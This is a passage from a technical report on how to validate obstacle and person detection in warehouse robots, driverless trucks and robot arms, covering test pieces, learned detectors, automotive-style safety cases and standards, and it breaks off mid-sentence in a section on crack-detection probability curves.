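The cylinder lying on the floor limits how high an installer can mount a scanner. Its top is 20 centimetres above the floor, the same height as the scanning plane in the earlier examples, so that scanner would at best just touch it. NIST mounted its scanner at 10 centimetres, where the plane cuts the cylinder at its widest point. Even at that height, the plane passes above a forearm lying flat on the floor. If a person has collapsed with one arm stretched towards the truck, the scanner may measure only the distance to the chest. The truck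 in the example would then stop about 0.3 metres from the chest, with the person's hand already under the truck.

Objects that hang over the path are harder to detect. The NIST team calculated what four flat scanning planes on their vehicle would cover and found large gaps between the planes. They then mounted one scanner to sweep a vertical plane and connected it to the brakes. The vehicle stopped for a leaning ladder and for a black mock-up of a forklift tine that moved into its path. It also stopped for a black plate above the floor, but only when the plate was in line with the scanner. A plate slightly to one side could have gone undetected.

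The team also recorded these objects with three-dimensional sensors, including a Kinect, a depth camera made for a games console. The recordings clearly showed the plate, the tine and a mannequin. The sensors weren't connected to the brakes, so the tests don't show that software would have found the objects and stopped the vehicle. The sensors also had no safety rating, and neither type could cover the vehicle's whole path alone. The team recommended that vehicles detect overhanging test pieces at the same distance as those on the floor.

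Bostelman and Shackleford's earlier experiments compared sensors using objects 1 to 4 metres away. One was a flash lidar, which illuminates the whole scene at once and measures a distance for each pixel.

| Object | Safety laser scanner | Ultrasonic sensor | Flash lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 × 600 mm cylinder, lying | Detected | Missed when turned by 15 degrees | Difficult at 2 m, missed beyond that |
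| Large flat plate | Detected at angles up to 45 degrees | At 45 degrees, wrong distance or missed | Missed beyond 1 m when covered in foil |
| Concrete block | Detected at angles up to 45 degrees | Missed at 45 degrees | Detected |
| Glass panel in a frame | Glass missed at 45 degrees | At 45 degrees, wrong distance or missed | Glass never detected |

An upright cylinder always has a strip of surface facing the sensor, however it is turned, while an angled flat board can reflect nearly all of an ultrasonic sensor's sound away. The cylinder is therefore easier for an ultrasonic sensor to detect than many ordinary objects, which is why Bostelman and Shackleford wanted the angled plate. They also suggested considering a glass test piece. They tested only a few arrangements, and their sensors are now old, so the table is evidence about which objects to test but provides little evidence about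 how often a current sensor misses them.

Safety scanners are not rated to detect glass, so a truck with a properly rated scanner can still drive into a glass door. *AOPDDR*, a glossary entry from the scanner manufacturer SICK, describes the detection of opaque objects, including dark clothing with very weak reflection. IEC 61496-3 mainly covers the protection of people and states that other requirements may be appropriate for machinery or products whose surfaces differ from people and their clothing.

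Very shiny objects can cause the opposite error. As the NIST vehicle approached a polished plate, false readings made the plate seem much closer than it was, and the vehicle repeatedly stopped and started. According to the industry, strong reflections blind the scanner, and the standard requires a blinded scanner to shut down. Stopping is safe for anyone in the path, but frequent stops can bring people close to a machine that may restart, as the bottling-plant death showed.

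Testers can use real objects as well as the cylinders. A guide from the standards organisation ASTM (2022) lists a pallet, racking, a ladder, a cable cover, a table, a cart, a drip stand, a chair, forklift tines and the three B56.5 test pieces. The list is deliberately short and includes objects with features that have interrupted vehicles' work. Passing tests with these objects is useful evidence about how a vehicle handles overhangs and thin legs. But one chair represents all chairs less well than one dark cylinder represents all trouser legs, because nobody has shown that the chair chosen is the hardest to detect.

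### Why a cylinder can't test a learned detector

A test piece is useful because a sensor that detects it should also detect larger or brighter objects. This doesn't hold for a neural network, which may detect the test cylinder but miss a kneeling worker who is wider and brighter. Making an object larger or brighter can raise or lower the network's score for it, so a tester can't tell in advance which object is hardest to detect.

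Testing a people-detecting camera system with a black cylinder provides little evidence of how well it detects kneeling workers. A system that ignores the cylinder may be working properly, and one that detects it may have been trained on cylinders. The tester needs varied people, or mannequins that the network has been shown to treat like people. To support the earlier limit of 1 miss in 20,000 encounters with kneeling people, the zero-failure formula requires about 60,000 independent encounters. At two minutes each, testing this one posture would take 2,000 hours.

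*Safe object detection in AMRs* (2024), a survey of research on mobile robots, identifies the same gap. A laser scanner's safety rating covers only detecting objects in predefined zones, not classifying them. Mean average precision can't replace that rating because it isn't linked to dangerous failures. The survey proposes other metrics and a three-phase validation.

### Amazon's Proteus tests

Amazon's warehouse robot Proteus moves among workers without a fence. Fennec Engineering's *Things that never happen keep happening* (2026) describes how Amazon Robotics tested the robot's perception. The certification company TÜV Rheinland approved the test scenarios in advance. At first, engineers placed standard test pieces by hand at set positions around the robot and moved others into its path as it drove. They also varied the lighting, switched on flashing beacons and put contamination in front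 of the sensors. For some of these challenges, they ran the test twice, resetting the robot in between, and then repeated it without the disturbance, which makes it possible to see what the disturbance changed.

Fennec sells the automated test cell that replaced this manual work. The cell controls the robot, moves the IEC 61496 test pieces, tracks their true positions and records what the robot detects. A test plan contains 64 tests, and Amazon's staff could complete the full campaign in three days. Previously, an engineer needed about two weeks just to compile the report, which was more than 200 pages long.

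The automation solves some problems with testing by hand. A person holding a test piece is also in the robot's view, so the robot may stop for the person and appear to have detected the piece. Hand placement is also too imprecise to find the exact edge of a detection zone. And if a full campaign takes three days, a developer has time to repeat it after every software update.

Thirty identical placements of one cylinder count as little more than one independent test. Even if all 64 tests in a plan were independent encounters with people and the robot passed every one, they would only rule out a miss probability above about 4.6%. The test pieces are suitable if detection depends mostly on size, position and reflectance. If any part of the safety function depends on a learned classifier, the programme would also need tests with varied people.

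Fennec's account is a supplier's marketing document and gives no detection results, such as how many tests the robot passed, which pieces it missed or how contamination affected it. The account shows that a company can run such a programme quickly, but not how safely Proteus detects people.

### Keeping learned perception out of the safety function

EHS Today's *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety* argues that AI can plan a robot's route but must never decide whether the robot stops for a worker, because nobody fully understands how an AI-based safety system will behave in every situation, and people may be unable to explain a wrong decision afterwards. The article recommends a separate safety layer with defined, verifiable logic that works even when the navigation software misreads the robot's surroundings.

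A safety scanner can detect many of its own faults and stop the truck, but a self-test can't reveal that a working neural network has failed to detect a kneeling worker, because the network's output looks the same as for an empty aisle.

A few test pieces can represent nearly everything a laser scanner has to detect, but nobody has found an equivalent set for a neural network. This difference matters more than the common distinction between deterministic safety and probabilistic AI, which David Brandt, the technology chief of Teradyne Robotics, uses in Automation World to explain why AI has been adopted so cautiously in robot safety. Detection by a laser scanner is also probabilistic, which is why IEC 61496-3 sets a minimum probability for it.

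Separation also has a drawback. EHS Today lists a misplaced ladder among warehouse irregularities. An independent horizontal scanner would miss a ladder leaning across an aisle above its scanning plane, but a camera with learned software might detect it. Preventing the camera from triggering the brakes would make the safety function easier to verify but would make the truck more likely to hit the ladder.

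A reasonable compromise is to let learned perception request a stop but never cancel one. The rated scanner can then still stop the truck on its own, so if the camera misses an object, the truck is no less safe than it would be without the camera. Bostelman and colleagues similarly suggested adding unrated 3D sensors to the rated ones. The manufacturer can't claim a rated level of protection from such a camera, so the site still needs another safeguard against raised forks, such as a rule that drivers lower them before parking. Workers also mustn't rely on the camera, and its false alarms must not cause unsafe restarts.

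This compromise doesn't work if the robot has to ignore some obstacles. *Safe object detection in AMRs* gives the example of outdoor delivery robots, which have to drive over kerbs and snow but stop for people. They would get stuck if a scanner stopped them for everything. The classifier therefore cancels some stops, and mistaking a person for snow could injure that person. The classifier would need evidence comparable to that for a conventional safety function. Such evidence is hard to obtain, as the 60,000 kneeling encounters show. Most warehouse robots can avoid this problem because staff can clear the aisle.

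### New sensors and their certificates

Sensor makers reply that a safety function can cover more of the space around a robot without being trained to recognise objects. Sonair sells an ultrasonic sensor that uses signal processing to locate echoes in three dimensions, and a sensor of this kind doesn't need to identify whether an object is a person. Sonair's chief executive, Knut Sandven, told Automation World that such sensors could let people work closer to robots and so allow smaller safety zones. NIST's results for angled surfaces give buyers a good reason to ask how Sonair's sensor performs with a board turned by 45 degrees, though NIST tested a much simpler ultrasonic sensor and Sonair's may not have the same weakness.

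The previous edition of IEC 61496-3 (IEC, 2018) introduced requirements and tests for three-dimensional optical devices, which emit infrared light and measure its reflection. Stereo cameras have a separate technical specification, IEC TS 61496-4-3, which was published in 2015 and revised in 2022. The Bureau of Indian Standards has adopted the revision. A stereo camera can stop a machine when an object is too close, without recognising the object.

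IEC TS 62998 applies to safety sensors, sensor combinations and environments that product standards such as IEC 61496 don't fully cover. Part 1 appeared in 2019, and part 3, on sensor technologies and algorithms, in 2023. The manufacturer specifies what the sensor must detect and in which conditions, and then has to provide evidence that it does so dependably. Manufacturers can therefore make a safety claim for a new sensor when no ready-made test piece fits. However, they also have to decide which people, objects and conditions the tests should represent, a difficult decision that they avoid when they can test with the black cylinder.

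The label "safety-certified" alone is therefore little evidence of how a system handles rare objects. Automation World reports that Sonair's sensor is now available in a certified version, but doesn't name the standard, the performance level or the test objects. Fennec reports that TÜV Rheinland has qualified its platform as a T2 tool. Under IEC 61508, T2 tools support testing or verification and could fail to reveal a fault. The qualification covers Fennec's tool and doesn't establish whether Proteus detects a person.

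IEC writes standards but leaves product certification to independent bodies, so a buyer has to read the certificate and the sensor's manual together. The buyer should identify the edition of the standard, the performance level, the smallest detectable object and its reflectance, the size of the detection zone and the permitted surroundings. IEC 61496-3, for instance, has no requirements or tests for outdoor use. The edition matters because the 2025 revision changed the minimum probability of detection for Type 2 devices, one of the classes in the standard. In Europe, conflicting national standards can remain until 31 October 2028, according to the Slovak version, ÚNMS SR's *Safety of machinery* (2025). A certificate that covers only detection in a zone doesn't support a claim that the robot recognises people.

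## Applying automotive validation methods to factories and warehouses

Some machines have to recognise people. A robot arm may need to stop for a worker but keep going when a driverless truck passes, and a black cylinder used as a test piece cannot show whether the system can tell them apart. Machine builders have therefore begun to borrow methods from car developers, who have worked with learned detectors for longer. These methods rely on things that warehouses often lack, such as crash statistics and large fleets. But warehouse traffic is slow, and the owner can change the building to reduce risk.

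| What validation depends on | Public roads | Factories and warehouses | Effect indoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalogue of conditions | Shared standards and public datasets | Usually written anew for each use | Hurts |
| Exposure data | Traffic counts and crash statistics | Mostly estimates | Hurts |
| Fleet size | Thousands of cars with the same software | Often a few dozen robots per site | Hurts, unless sites pool their logs |
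| Variation between sites | Common rules, signs and markings | Layout, light and clothing differ | Hurts when a robot moves |
| Speed | High | Often below 2 m/s | Helps |
| Stopping | Can cause a rear-end crash | Usually safe | Helps |
| Control of the surroundings | Almost none | Owner can change layout, light and rules | Helps |

A car developer can start from a standard vocabulary for road conditions and from recordings such as nuScenes. According to Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, industrial automation has no standard description of operating conditions, partly because its uses vary so widely. A safety manager also has no published figure for exposure, such as how often people kneel in aisles, whereas Kalra and Paddock could start from a published rate of deaths per mile.

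Small fleets also provide data on rare objects slowly. Twenty robots encounter an object that appears once in 50,000 robot-hours about twice a year. A manufacturer with 2,000 robots at 100 similar sites would have data on about 200 encounters a year if its customers shared their logs.

Low speed makes detection easier. Schmitt, Nava and Beam contrast a sensor designed for speeds up to 2 metres per second with an application that reaches 67 metres per second in *When Automotive Safety Meets Machinery Safety*. At the same deceleration, braking from the higher speed takes over 1,100 times the distance. A slow robot can therefore detect an object at closer range, where it covers more pixels. In the same camera, a person 3 metres away covers about 400 times as many pixels as one 60 metres away.

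Stopping is also less dangerous off public roads. Kivikangas, Koskinen and colleagues (2024), in *D4.7 Safety and SOTIF Assessment Report*, assessed a group of automated logistics vehicles. They gave unexpected braking that leads to a rear collision grade C at 20 km/h on a public road, but only grade A at 10 km/h on a private one. A stop can still do harm indoors if a forklift drops its load, or if the machine restarts while someone is clearing the obstacle.

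The biggest advantage may be that the owner controls the site, whereas a car developer can't move a school away from a road. Suppose that at the site where people kneel in the robot's path once in 50 hours, they kneel because of a packing table beside the aisle. Showing that the robot meets the limit there of 1 miss in 20,000 takes about 60,000 clean tests. If the owner moves the table and people kneel there only once in 500 hours, 6,000 clean tests are enough. But someone has to check that people do kneel less often and that nobody moves the table back.

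### A person detector for a robot arm

Kurzidem and colleagues at Fraunhofer IKS, a German research institute, studied a production hall in which a fixed robot arm works among trained staff and automated guided vehicles (AGVs), driverless trucks that carry goods. The arm has to stop when a person comes near and carry on when an AGV does. They assumed that the AGVs have their own conventional safety functions. The team recreated the hall in a laboratory and mounted three cameras on the ceiling. Each recorded colour and distance from a different angle, so that a person hidden from one camera might be visible to another.

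The operational design domain takes its structure from PAS 1883, a British specification for automated driving with the same three groups of conditions as ISO 34503. Its contents come from industrial standards on climate, body measurements and collaborative robots. One entry limits walking speed to 1.6 metres per second, the speed of arms and legs to 2 metres per second, and acceleration to 2 metres per second squared. A worker who runs to catch a falling box is therefore outside the domain, although trained workers sometimes run.

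The risk assessment required forceful collisions between the robot arm and a person to be improbable. This requirement led to a limit for the detector of fewer than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, the upper end of performance level (PL) b. Requiring PL d would have made the limit ten times stricter.

The test set has 2,520 frames in which people appear 7,532 times. The detector missed 1,897 of these appearances, or about 25%. The team had deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were fully covered, so the figure isn't a miss rate for ordinary work. The difficult situations fell into three groups:

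- **Occlusion:** a person carries a box that hides most of their body from a camera.
- **Pose:** a person bends down to tie a shoe, crouches or lies on the floor.
- **Clothing:** a person wears a fire-protection suit or something else that the training images seldom show.

Kurzidem and colleagues don't report how many misses belong to each group. The remedy depends on those numbers, because extra cameras can provide a view around a box, but a fire-protection suit looks unusual from every angle.

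### Why nine frames are not enough

A miss rate of 25% is far too high, so the team considered combining several frames. If the system reports a person whenever at least one of the last n frames contains a detection, it overlooks the person only if all n frames miss. Kurzidem and colleagues required

0.2518ⁿ < 0.00001,

which gives n = 9, since 0.2518⁹ is about 0.000004. They state that this works only if the frames are independent and the detector has no systematic weaknesses. Their own examples make that unlikely, because tying a shoe takes much longer than nine frames and a fire-protection suit stays on for the whole visit.

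The calculation has a second problem, which would remain even if every frame were independent. The left side is the probability of overlooking someone in one group of nine frames, while the limit on the right is in failures per hour. To compare them, a tester has to know how many such groups occur in an hour.

Suppose the cameras record ten frames a second and one person is always in the area. An hour then has 36,000 frames, or 4,000 separate groups of nine. If the system makes one decision per group, it overlooks the person about 4,000 × 0.000004 = 0.016 times an hour, or once in 61 hours. If it checks the last nine frames after every new frame, a run of nine or more misses can begin at any frame, and one begins about once in nine hours.

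| Assumption | Failures per hour with nine frames | Multiple of the PL b limit |
|---|---|---|
| One person enters per hour, only the first nine frames matter, frames independent | 0.000004 | 0.4 |
| Person always present, separate groups, frames independent | 0.016 | 1,600 |
| Person always present, check after every frame, frames independent | 0.11 | 11,000 |
| One person enters per hour, 5% of people missed in every frame | 0.05 | 5,000 |

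If the system checked after every frame and a person were always present, it would need 16 independent frames to meet the limit. That takes 1.6 seconds, in which someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers almost 2.6 metres. The installer would have to add this distance to the zone around the arm. False alarms would also stop the arm more often, because a single detection in any of the 16 frames would be enough.

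No number of frames helps in the table's last row. Suppose the detector misses 5% of people in every frame and 21% of frames for everyone else, which gives the same average of about 25%. The chance of overlooking a person in n frames is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.21ⁿ.

The second term soon becomes negligible, leaving only the first, which is constant. If one person enters per hour, the limit would allow the detector to persistently miss at most 1 person in 100,000. Showing that with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 independent encounters without a persistent miss.

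As a fallback, the team added motion detection that uses no machine learning. It can detect someone in unfamiliar clothing as long as they move, but it has little to detect when a person crouches and stays still. AGVs also move, so the system still has to distinguish them from people. If it mistakes a worker for an AGV, the arm keeps going. Kurzidem and colleagues left evaluating their remedies to the next round of development.

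Fraunhofer IKS's *PROTECT* page, which covers the wider project, describes three speed zones around the arm. The arm runs at full speed when a person is in the outer zone, slows when they are in the middle zone and stops when they are in the inner zone. This gives the detector more than one chance to find someone before they reach the arm. But if the detector misses a person in every frame, they can walk through all three zones without the arm slowing or stopping.

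### Four logistics vehicles on a test track

The assessment by Kivikangas and colleagues was part of AWARD, an EU-funded project on automated logistics vehicles in bad weather. They tested a forklift, an airport baggage tractor, a port tug and a truck that moves detachable cargo containers. These vehicles fall between the automotive and industrial settings because some of them also use public roads.

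The project took much of its method from automotive validation. It described the operating domain using NHTSA guidelines, graded hazards with the automotive scheme and organised the assessment around ISO 21448. To choose tests, the team rated each condition's exposure and severity as 0, 0.5 or 1. Combining the conditions gave more than 1,000 scenarios per vehicle, and the team used the ratings to identify the most critical ones. This is a reasonable way to choose tests, but the ratings don't provide an exposure rate. For example, the team gave an icy road an exposure of 0.5, which could mean ten days a year or fifty.

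The team had to set its own pass criteria because few rules for automated vehicles contain concrete numbers. It took human speeds of 1.6 and 2 metres per second from ISO 13855, a machinery standard. A vehicle approaching an obstacle had to stop 2 metres away, give or take a metre, and could not lose sight of it for more than 0.2 seconds at a time. The 0.2-second limit is useful because it applies to consecutive misses.

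The track tests in St. Valentin, Austria, exposed several failures with ordinary objects:

| Vehicle | Problem found |
|---|---|
| Container truck | Did not detect a pallet 14.4 cm high |
| Forklift | Did not detect objects 29 and 39 cm high |
| Port tug | Detected medium-sized objects in its stopping zone but not in its slowing zone; missed vehicles approaching from the side at a roundabout |
| Baggage tractor | Small blind spots at its sides |

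Pallets are common where these vehicles work. A test with only car and pedestrian dummies would have missed the problem, which is a good reason to choose test objects from the site.

The team repeated each scenario about 20 times to check that the vehicle behaved consistently. Even 20 independent runs without a failure would only rule out a failure probability above 14%, and these runs were near-repeats, so they provide weaker evidence. Tests like these can reveal a missed pallet but not show that misses are rare.

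Rain caused the opposite error. In heavy rain, several vehicles detected the drops as small obstacles and made emergency stops, so the team had to abandon many scenarios. The container truck did worse than the others because its software lacked a rain filter. On the baggage tractor, water also collected on the sensor rack faster than it could drain. The developer's simulation didn't reproduce this buildup because it included rain but not the design of the sensor housing.

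The assessment also shows how much pedestrian safety depends on the brakes. The baggage tractor reacts in about 0.3 seconds, and a pedestrian who enters its side zone at 1.6 metres per second reaches its path after 0.84 seconds. Kivikangas and colleagues recommended raising the maximum deceleration from 3.5 to around 5.6 metres per second squared, to achieve an average of about 4. At that average, a tractor travelling at 15 km/h would still be moving at about 2 metres per second when the pedestrian stepped in front of it. Stopping by then would require an average deceleration of 7.7 metres per second squared, so the recommended change reduces the harm but does not prevent every collision.

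In simulation, a pedestrian ran out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h. The tractor avoided a collision if it was at least 10 metres away at that moment, but not at 7.5 metres. With a fully loaded trailer, it hit the pedestrian from 10 metres as well. These results depend on the pedestrian's running speed, which is well above the walking speed in the pass criteria.

After these tests, the project let all four vehicles continue testing, but only under human supervision. It also asked test sites to handle unsolved problems through infrastructure, access control or extra duties for the safety operator.

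### How a warehouse robot can fail without a fault

*Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) applies STPA, the analysis of a controller's possible commands, to a warehouse robot with a laser scanner, a depth camera and a neural network. The robot travels among workers at up to 2 metres per second. Negri heads Amazon Robotics' safety centre.

The analysis finds nine unsafe control actions. One is a missing stop command when a person is within braking distance. Another is a command to resume moving because the network's confidence has recovered, although a person is still 0.8 metres away. This unsafe restart resembles the Washington State case, in which a forklift restarted above a worker. A test that ends when the robot stops would not expose it.

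Negri then works out how such actions could come about. In most of his selected scenarios the cause is a wrong assumption or an unexpected interaction, with no hardware fault:

- Another robot passes and blocks the laser scanner for 67 milliseconds, just as a person steps into the hidden area.
- Workers wear yellow vests, which the training data did not represent well.
- New lighting has a cooler colour, and accuracy falls from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months.
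- Fifty robots share a system designed for 20, and its delay grows from 22 to 180 milliseconds.

At 2 metres per second, the extra delay in the last scenario lets a robot travel another 32 centimetres. A test with one robot in an empty aisle would not reveal this delay. Negri's operating domain includes a maximum number of robots per zone, whereas road developers don't usually need to limit how many of their cars share a street.

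The domain also requires between 1,000 and 10,000 lux of light, at least ten times the minimum in the earlier claim about kneeling people.

STPA doesn't measure how often any of this happens. Negri sets a target of detecting at least 98% of hazards across 50,000 scenarios. If someone kneels in the robot's path once every 50 hours, a 2% miss rate means one missed encounter every 2,500 hours, unless something else stops the robot. That is 400 times the rate the example site tolerates.

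The figures are targets for a design still in development. Negri proposes a 30-day pilot with ten robots, followed by a six-month trial with 120. Running around the clock, the robots would log about 7,200 hours in the pilot and 526,000 in the trial. If the longer trial had no dangerous misses, it would rule out a rate above about one in 175,000 hours, which isn't enough to show that the design meets the PL d limit of one in a million hours. The trial could still be worthwhile because it would collect the exposure data that warehouses lack and might reveal causes that the analysts missed.

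### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Track tests, simulations and hazard analyses each support part of a safety claim. A safety case joins them in a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. For the robot and the kneeling workers, it could contain these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What to redo at a new site |
|---|---|---|
| People kneel in its path at most once in 50 hours | Count from fixed cameras | Repeat the count |
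| It misses at most 1 in 20,000 of them | Staged tests, plus simulation checked against them | Add tests with local clothing, light and backgrounds |
| It stops in time after a detection | Braking tests | Repeat with the local floor and heaviest load |
| It stays stopped until a safe reset | Tests of the restart logic and of the reset procedure | Check the reset position and train staff |
| Unlisted objects add little risk | Log of new object types, with tests of how well it detects them | Start a new log |

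The argument needs every row, and writing the claims down exposes gaps, such as a braking test that nobody did with a full load.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, from the University of York, provide a method for the learned part. AMLAS has six stages:

1. Define what the learned component has to do for the whole system to be safe.
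2. Turn this into requirements that a tester can measure.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and test it during development.
5. Verify the model with data that had no influence on its training.
6. Install it in the system and test the two together.

Each stage of AMLAS ends with a written argument and its evidence, and a failure in one stage can send developers back to an earlier one. AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that system engineers have already set the right safety requirements, so on its own it would not reveal that nobody had specified a manual reset.

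*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs in a driving simulator. When the radar predicts a collision within 4 seconds, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. The team chose an extremely simple domain: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who is upright. The safety case was still large, because AMLAS calls for 34 separate pieces of evidence.

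The requirements limit runs of misses as well as the average miss rate. The network may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and in 99% of five-frame sequences it may not miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in more than one frame. Using both limits is better than using an average alone, but it can still favour the wrong detector. A detector that misses 7% of frames independently fails, because about 4% of its sequences contain two or more misses. A detector that misses the same 1% of pedestrians in every frame and always finds the rest meets both limits, although it could be more dangerous on a robot arm.

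Borg and colleagues took more care with the data. They simulated 4,928 encounters with eight pedestrian figures, each in 616 combinations of speed, direction and distance. They used three figures for training, two for testing during development and three for the final verification, so the network had to detect figures it had never seen, including a child and a construction worker. Engineers who had not developed the model ran the final verification. But its 1,848 encounters contain only three appearances. If appearance decides whether the network succeeds, three successes only rule out a miss probability above 63%.

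A warehouse shouldn't copy a car's design without checking its assumptions. Borg and colleagues regard needless emergency braking as potentially fatal, so SMIRK uses a separate network to reject images that look unlike the training data. Once the network rejects an object, SMIRK continues to reject it and doesn't brake for it. It could therefore fail to brake for a pedestrian in strange clothing. Stopping is usually safe in a warehouse, so a robot there should slow down or stop for anything unfamiliar.

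### Moving to a new site

The AMLAS argument refers throughout to a description of the operating environment. If a robot moves to a building with different lighting, clothing or walkways, its owner has to check whether that description still holds. Schmitt and colleagues note that integrators often combine machinery into one-off installations, and that suppliers must therefore state their assumptions and each party's responsibilities precisely. For example, a camera maker may know the range of light levels tested, but only the site's operator knows how dark the aisles get in winter.

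An average miss rate across many sites can hide a much higher rate at a few of them. Suppose a detector misses 0.1% of people at 95 sites and 5% at five others, where staff wear a uniform that was missing from the training data. If every site has the same number of encounters, the average is about 0.35%, and the rate at the five sites is more than 14 times that.

A site can't repeat 60,000 tests, but it may not need to. If it stages 59 independent encounters with its own clothing, light and backgrounds and the detector misses none, it can rule out a miss probability of 5% or more with 95% confidence. These tests would usually expose a problem like the one at the five bad sites. To support the stricter limit of 1 in 20,000, the site still needs the manufacturer's larger test and an argument that it resembles the places where that test was run. If the clothing is new to the detector, 59 tests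 are too few to replace that argument.

Some of the site tests should be exploratory. Ortega, Hochgeschwender and Berger, in *Testing Service Robots in the Field*, studied ten months of tests on a disinfection robot that has to switch off its ultraviolet lamps when a person is near. The engineers had specified person-detection tests by distance, angle, posture and occlusion, but in the field they tried further variations, often in response to something unexpected. The specified tests all took place in one room, in natural light and with one person, so even this programme left obvious gaps for a busy hospital or factory.

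Ortega and colleagues also found many log files that nobody had linked to a test report. Such files are nearly useless in a safety case, because an assessor can't tell which software ran or what the test was meant to show. Automatically recording the site, software version, lighting and test conditions would prevent this.

A robot may need revalidation even if it stays in the same building, because a new lamp type, a seasonal uniform or twice as many robots can change the conditions it works in. The safety case should therefore name the changes that require new tests, and someone at the site has to know about them before ordering, for example, new lamps.

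### Standards and law in late 2026

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is dedicated to machine learning in the safety functions of road vehicles. It sets out a cycle of requirements, data collection, design, evaluation and correction. Kurzidem and colleagues followed that cycle for the robot arm, but a factory machine can't conform to ISO/PAS 8800 because it isn't a road vehicle.

The equivalent for other industries is ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI. Kurzidem and colleagues describe it as the most promising upcoming standard but say developers can't apply it yet. In March 2026, Negri still listed it as expected that year. In the meantime, developers have ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that describes methods without setting requirements.

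The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, covers the robot in part 1 and its installation in part 2. Kurzidem and colleagues conclude that machinery standards in general hold AI to the same requirements as conventional software, but give little guidance on which models, remedies or measures would satisfy those requirements. A developer may therefore know that a person detector needs performance level d (PL d), but not how to show that a neural network achieves it.

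Schmitt and colleagues, whose firm advises companies on transferring automotive methods to industry, warn that automotive grade D and machinery grade PL e are not directly equivalent. The grades rest on different assumptions about exposure, design and fault detection, so a supplier can't rely on an automotive grade alone and has to compare the underlying evidence.

Under the text adopted in 2023, a new European Machinery Regulation replaces the Machinery Directive from January 2027. Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components whose behaviour evolves fully or partly through machine learning. The wording leaves some doubt about whether this includes a network that learns during development and then stays fixed. A manufacturer of a person detector that uses machine learning would be wise to settle this with an assessment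 body early, because it affects who has to examine the evidence.

An independent assessor still needs a criterion to assess against. At the end of 2025, Fraunhofer IKS discussed its detector with machine builders, sensor makers and the German inspection organisation TÜV. The institute still describes the safety of AI components as an open issue.

### What injury records omit

Accident records often describe the injury but include little about the sensors, which makes it hard to tell from them how often missed detections injure workers. For example, The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* relays an entry from the US workplace regulator OSHA. On 12 June 2021, an employee was working on one AGV when a second approached and hit him in the leg with its forks. He went to hospital with a broken leg.

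The summary doesn't give a cause. The forks may have been above the scanning plane, or the vehicle may have been driving towards him from a side without a sensor. The scanner may also have detected him too late, or someone may have switched off its protective field for maintenance. An engineer would need a different test for each explanation. Without knowing the cause, we would be guessing whether to count the case as a perception failure.

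Injury records also leave out encounters that ended without injury. An injury count reflects the harm rate λ × p × q but can't separate its factors. If people enter the path once every 50 hours, a detector that misses 1 in 1,000 of them causes one injury per million hours when 5% of its misses end in injury. A detector that misses 1 in 20 has the same injury rate when only 0.1% of its misses do, perhaps because workers have learned to jump aside. The difference might not show in the records until a new employee arrived who hadn't learned to do that.

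The NTSB could reconstruct the Tempe crash because the car had stored what its software detected from one moment to the next. A factory investigator would need similar data from the truck: what each sensor reported, which protective field was active, when the brakes received a command and who reset the machine. Sites should keep the same records for near misses, because these are more frequent than injuries and can reveal a missed detection before anyone is hurt.

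## Proving that inspection systems catch rare defects

A missed defect often leaves even less of a record than a robot's near miss. If an inspection camera misses a crack in a turbine blade, the blade looks like any other until it breaks, perhaps years later. A faulty weld can open under load, and a metal particle inside a battery cell can cause a short circuit and a fire. Particles in injectable drugs go directly into patients, and BioPharm International's *Improving Visual Inspection* charts US recall notices for them from 2010 to 2017.

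Natural defects of this kind are too rare to collect in large numbers. If one battery cell in 100,000 has a dangerous flaw, a manufacturer would have to make about 30 million cells to obtain the 299 flawed ones that a claim of 99% detection requires. Someone would also have to find those 299 with a better method than the one under test. Papers with Code's *ISP-AD* (2025) describes a screen-printing dataset with 312,674 fault-free samples, 245,664 synthetic defects and only 711 real defects from the factory floor. Engineers have long solved the problem similarly, by making or planting defects and measuring how many the system finds.

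### The probability-of-detection curve

Aircraft engineers look for cracks with non-destructive testing, methods such as ultrasound that leave the part intact. The main handbook on measuring how well these methods work is the US Department of Defense's *Nondestructive Evaluation System Reliability Assessment* (2009), which offers guidance but sets no requirements. In outline, a manufacturer makes test parts with cracks of known sizes and mixes in sound ones. Inspectors examine them all without knowing which are cracked.

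If each result is simply a hit or a miss, analysts usually fit a logistic curve for the probability of detection (POD) of a crack of size a:

POD(a) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(b₀ + b₁ ln a)]).

Analysts choose the values of b₀ and b₁ that make the observed hits and misses most probable. Statistical Engineering's *How hit/miss models work* calls it inefficient to instead group the cracks by size and count the hits in each group. Narrow groups contain too few cracks to give a reliable percentage, and wide groups hide how detection changes with crack size.

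Suppose the fit gives b₀ = 0 and b₁ = 4, with a in millimetres. The odds of detection then grow with the fourth power of the crack's length:

| Crack length | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
| 0.5 mm | 6% |
| 1.0 mm | 50% |
| 1.73 mm | 90% |
| 2.0 mm | 94% |
| 3.0 mm | 99% |

The crack size with a 90% probability of detection is called a90, and in this example it is 1.73 millimetres. This estimate comes from a limited number of test parts, so the true value could be larger. Engineers therefore use a90/95, the upper 95% confidence limit on a90. With 60 cracks spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.3 to 3.3 millimetres, a90/95 would be about 2.3 millimetres. With 240 cracks it would fall to about 2.0 millimetres, although the inspection method would be no better.

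Engineers use this figure to decide when to inspect again. They assume that the last inspection missed a crack of this size and calculate how long the crack would take to grow to a dangerous length. If that takes 8,000 flights, inspecting every 4,000 gives them another chance to find it.

A simpler approach tests only one crack size. AFGROW's *POD Analysis*, part of a handbook on damage tolerance in aircraft, explains that analysts then need only the binomial distribution. If a method detected just 90% of cracks of that size, it would find 29 out of 29 with a probability of

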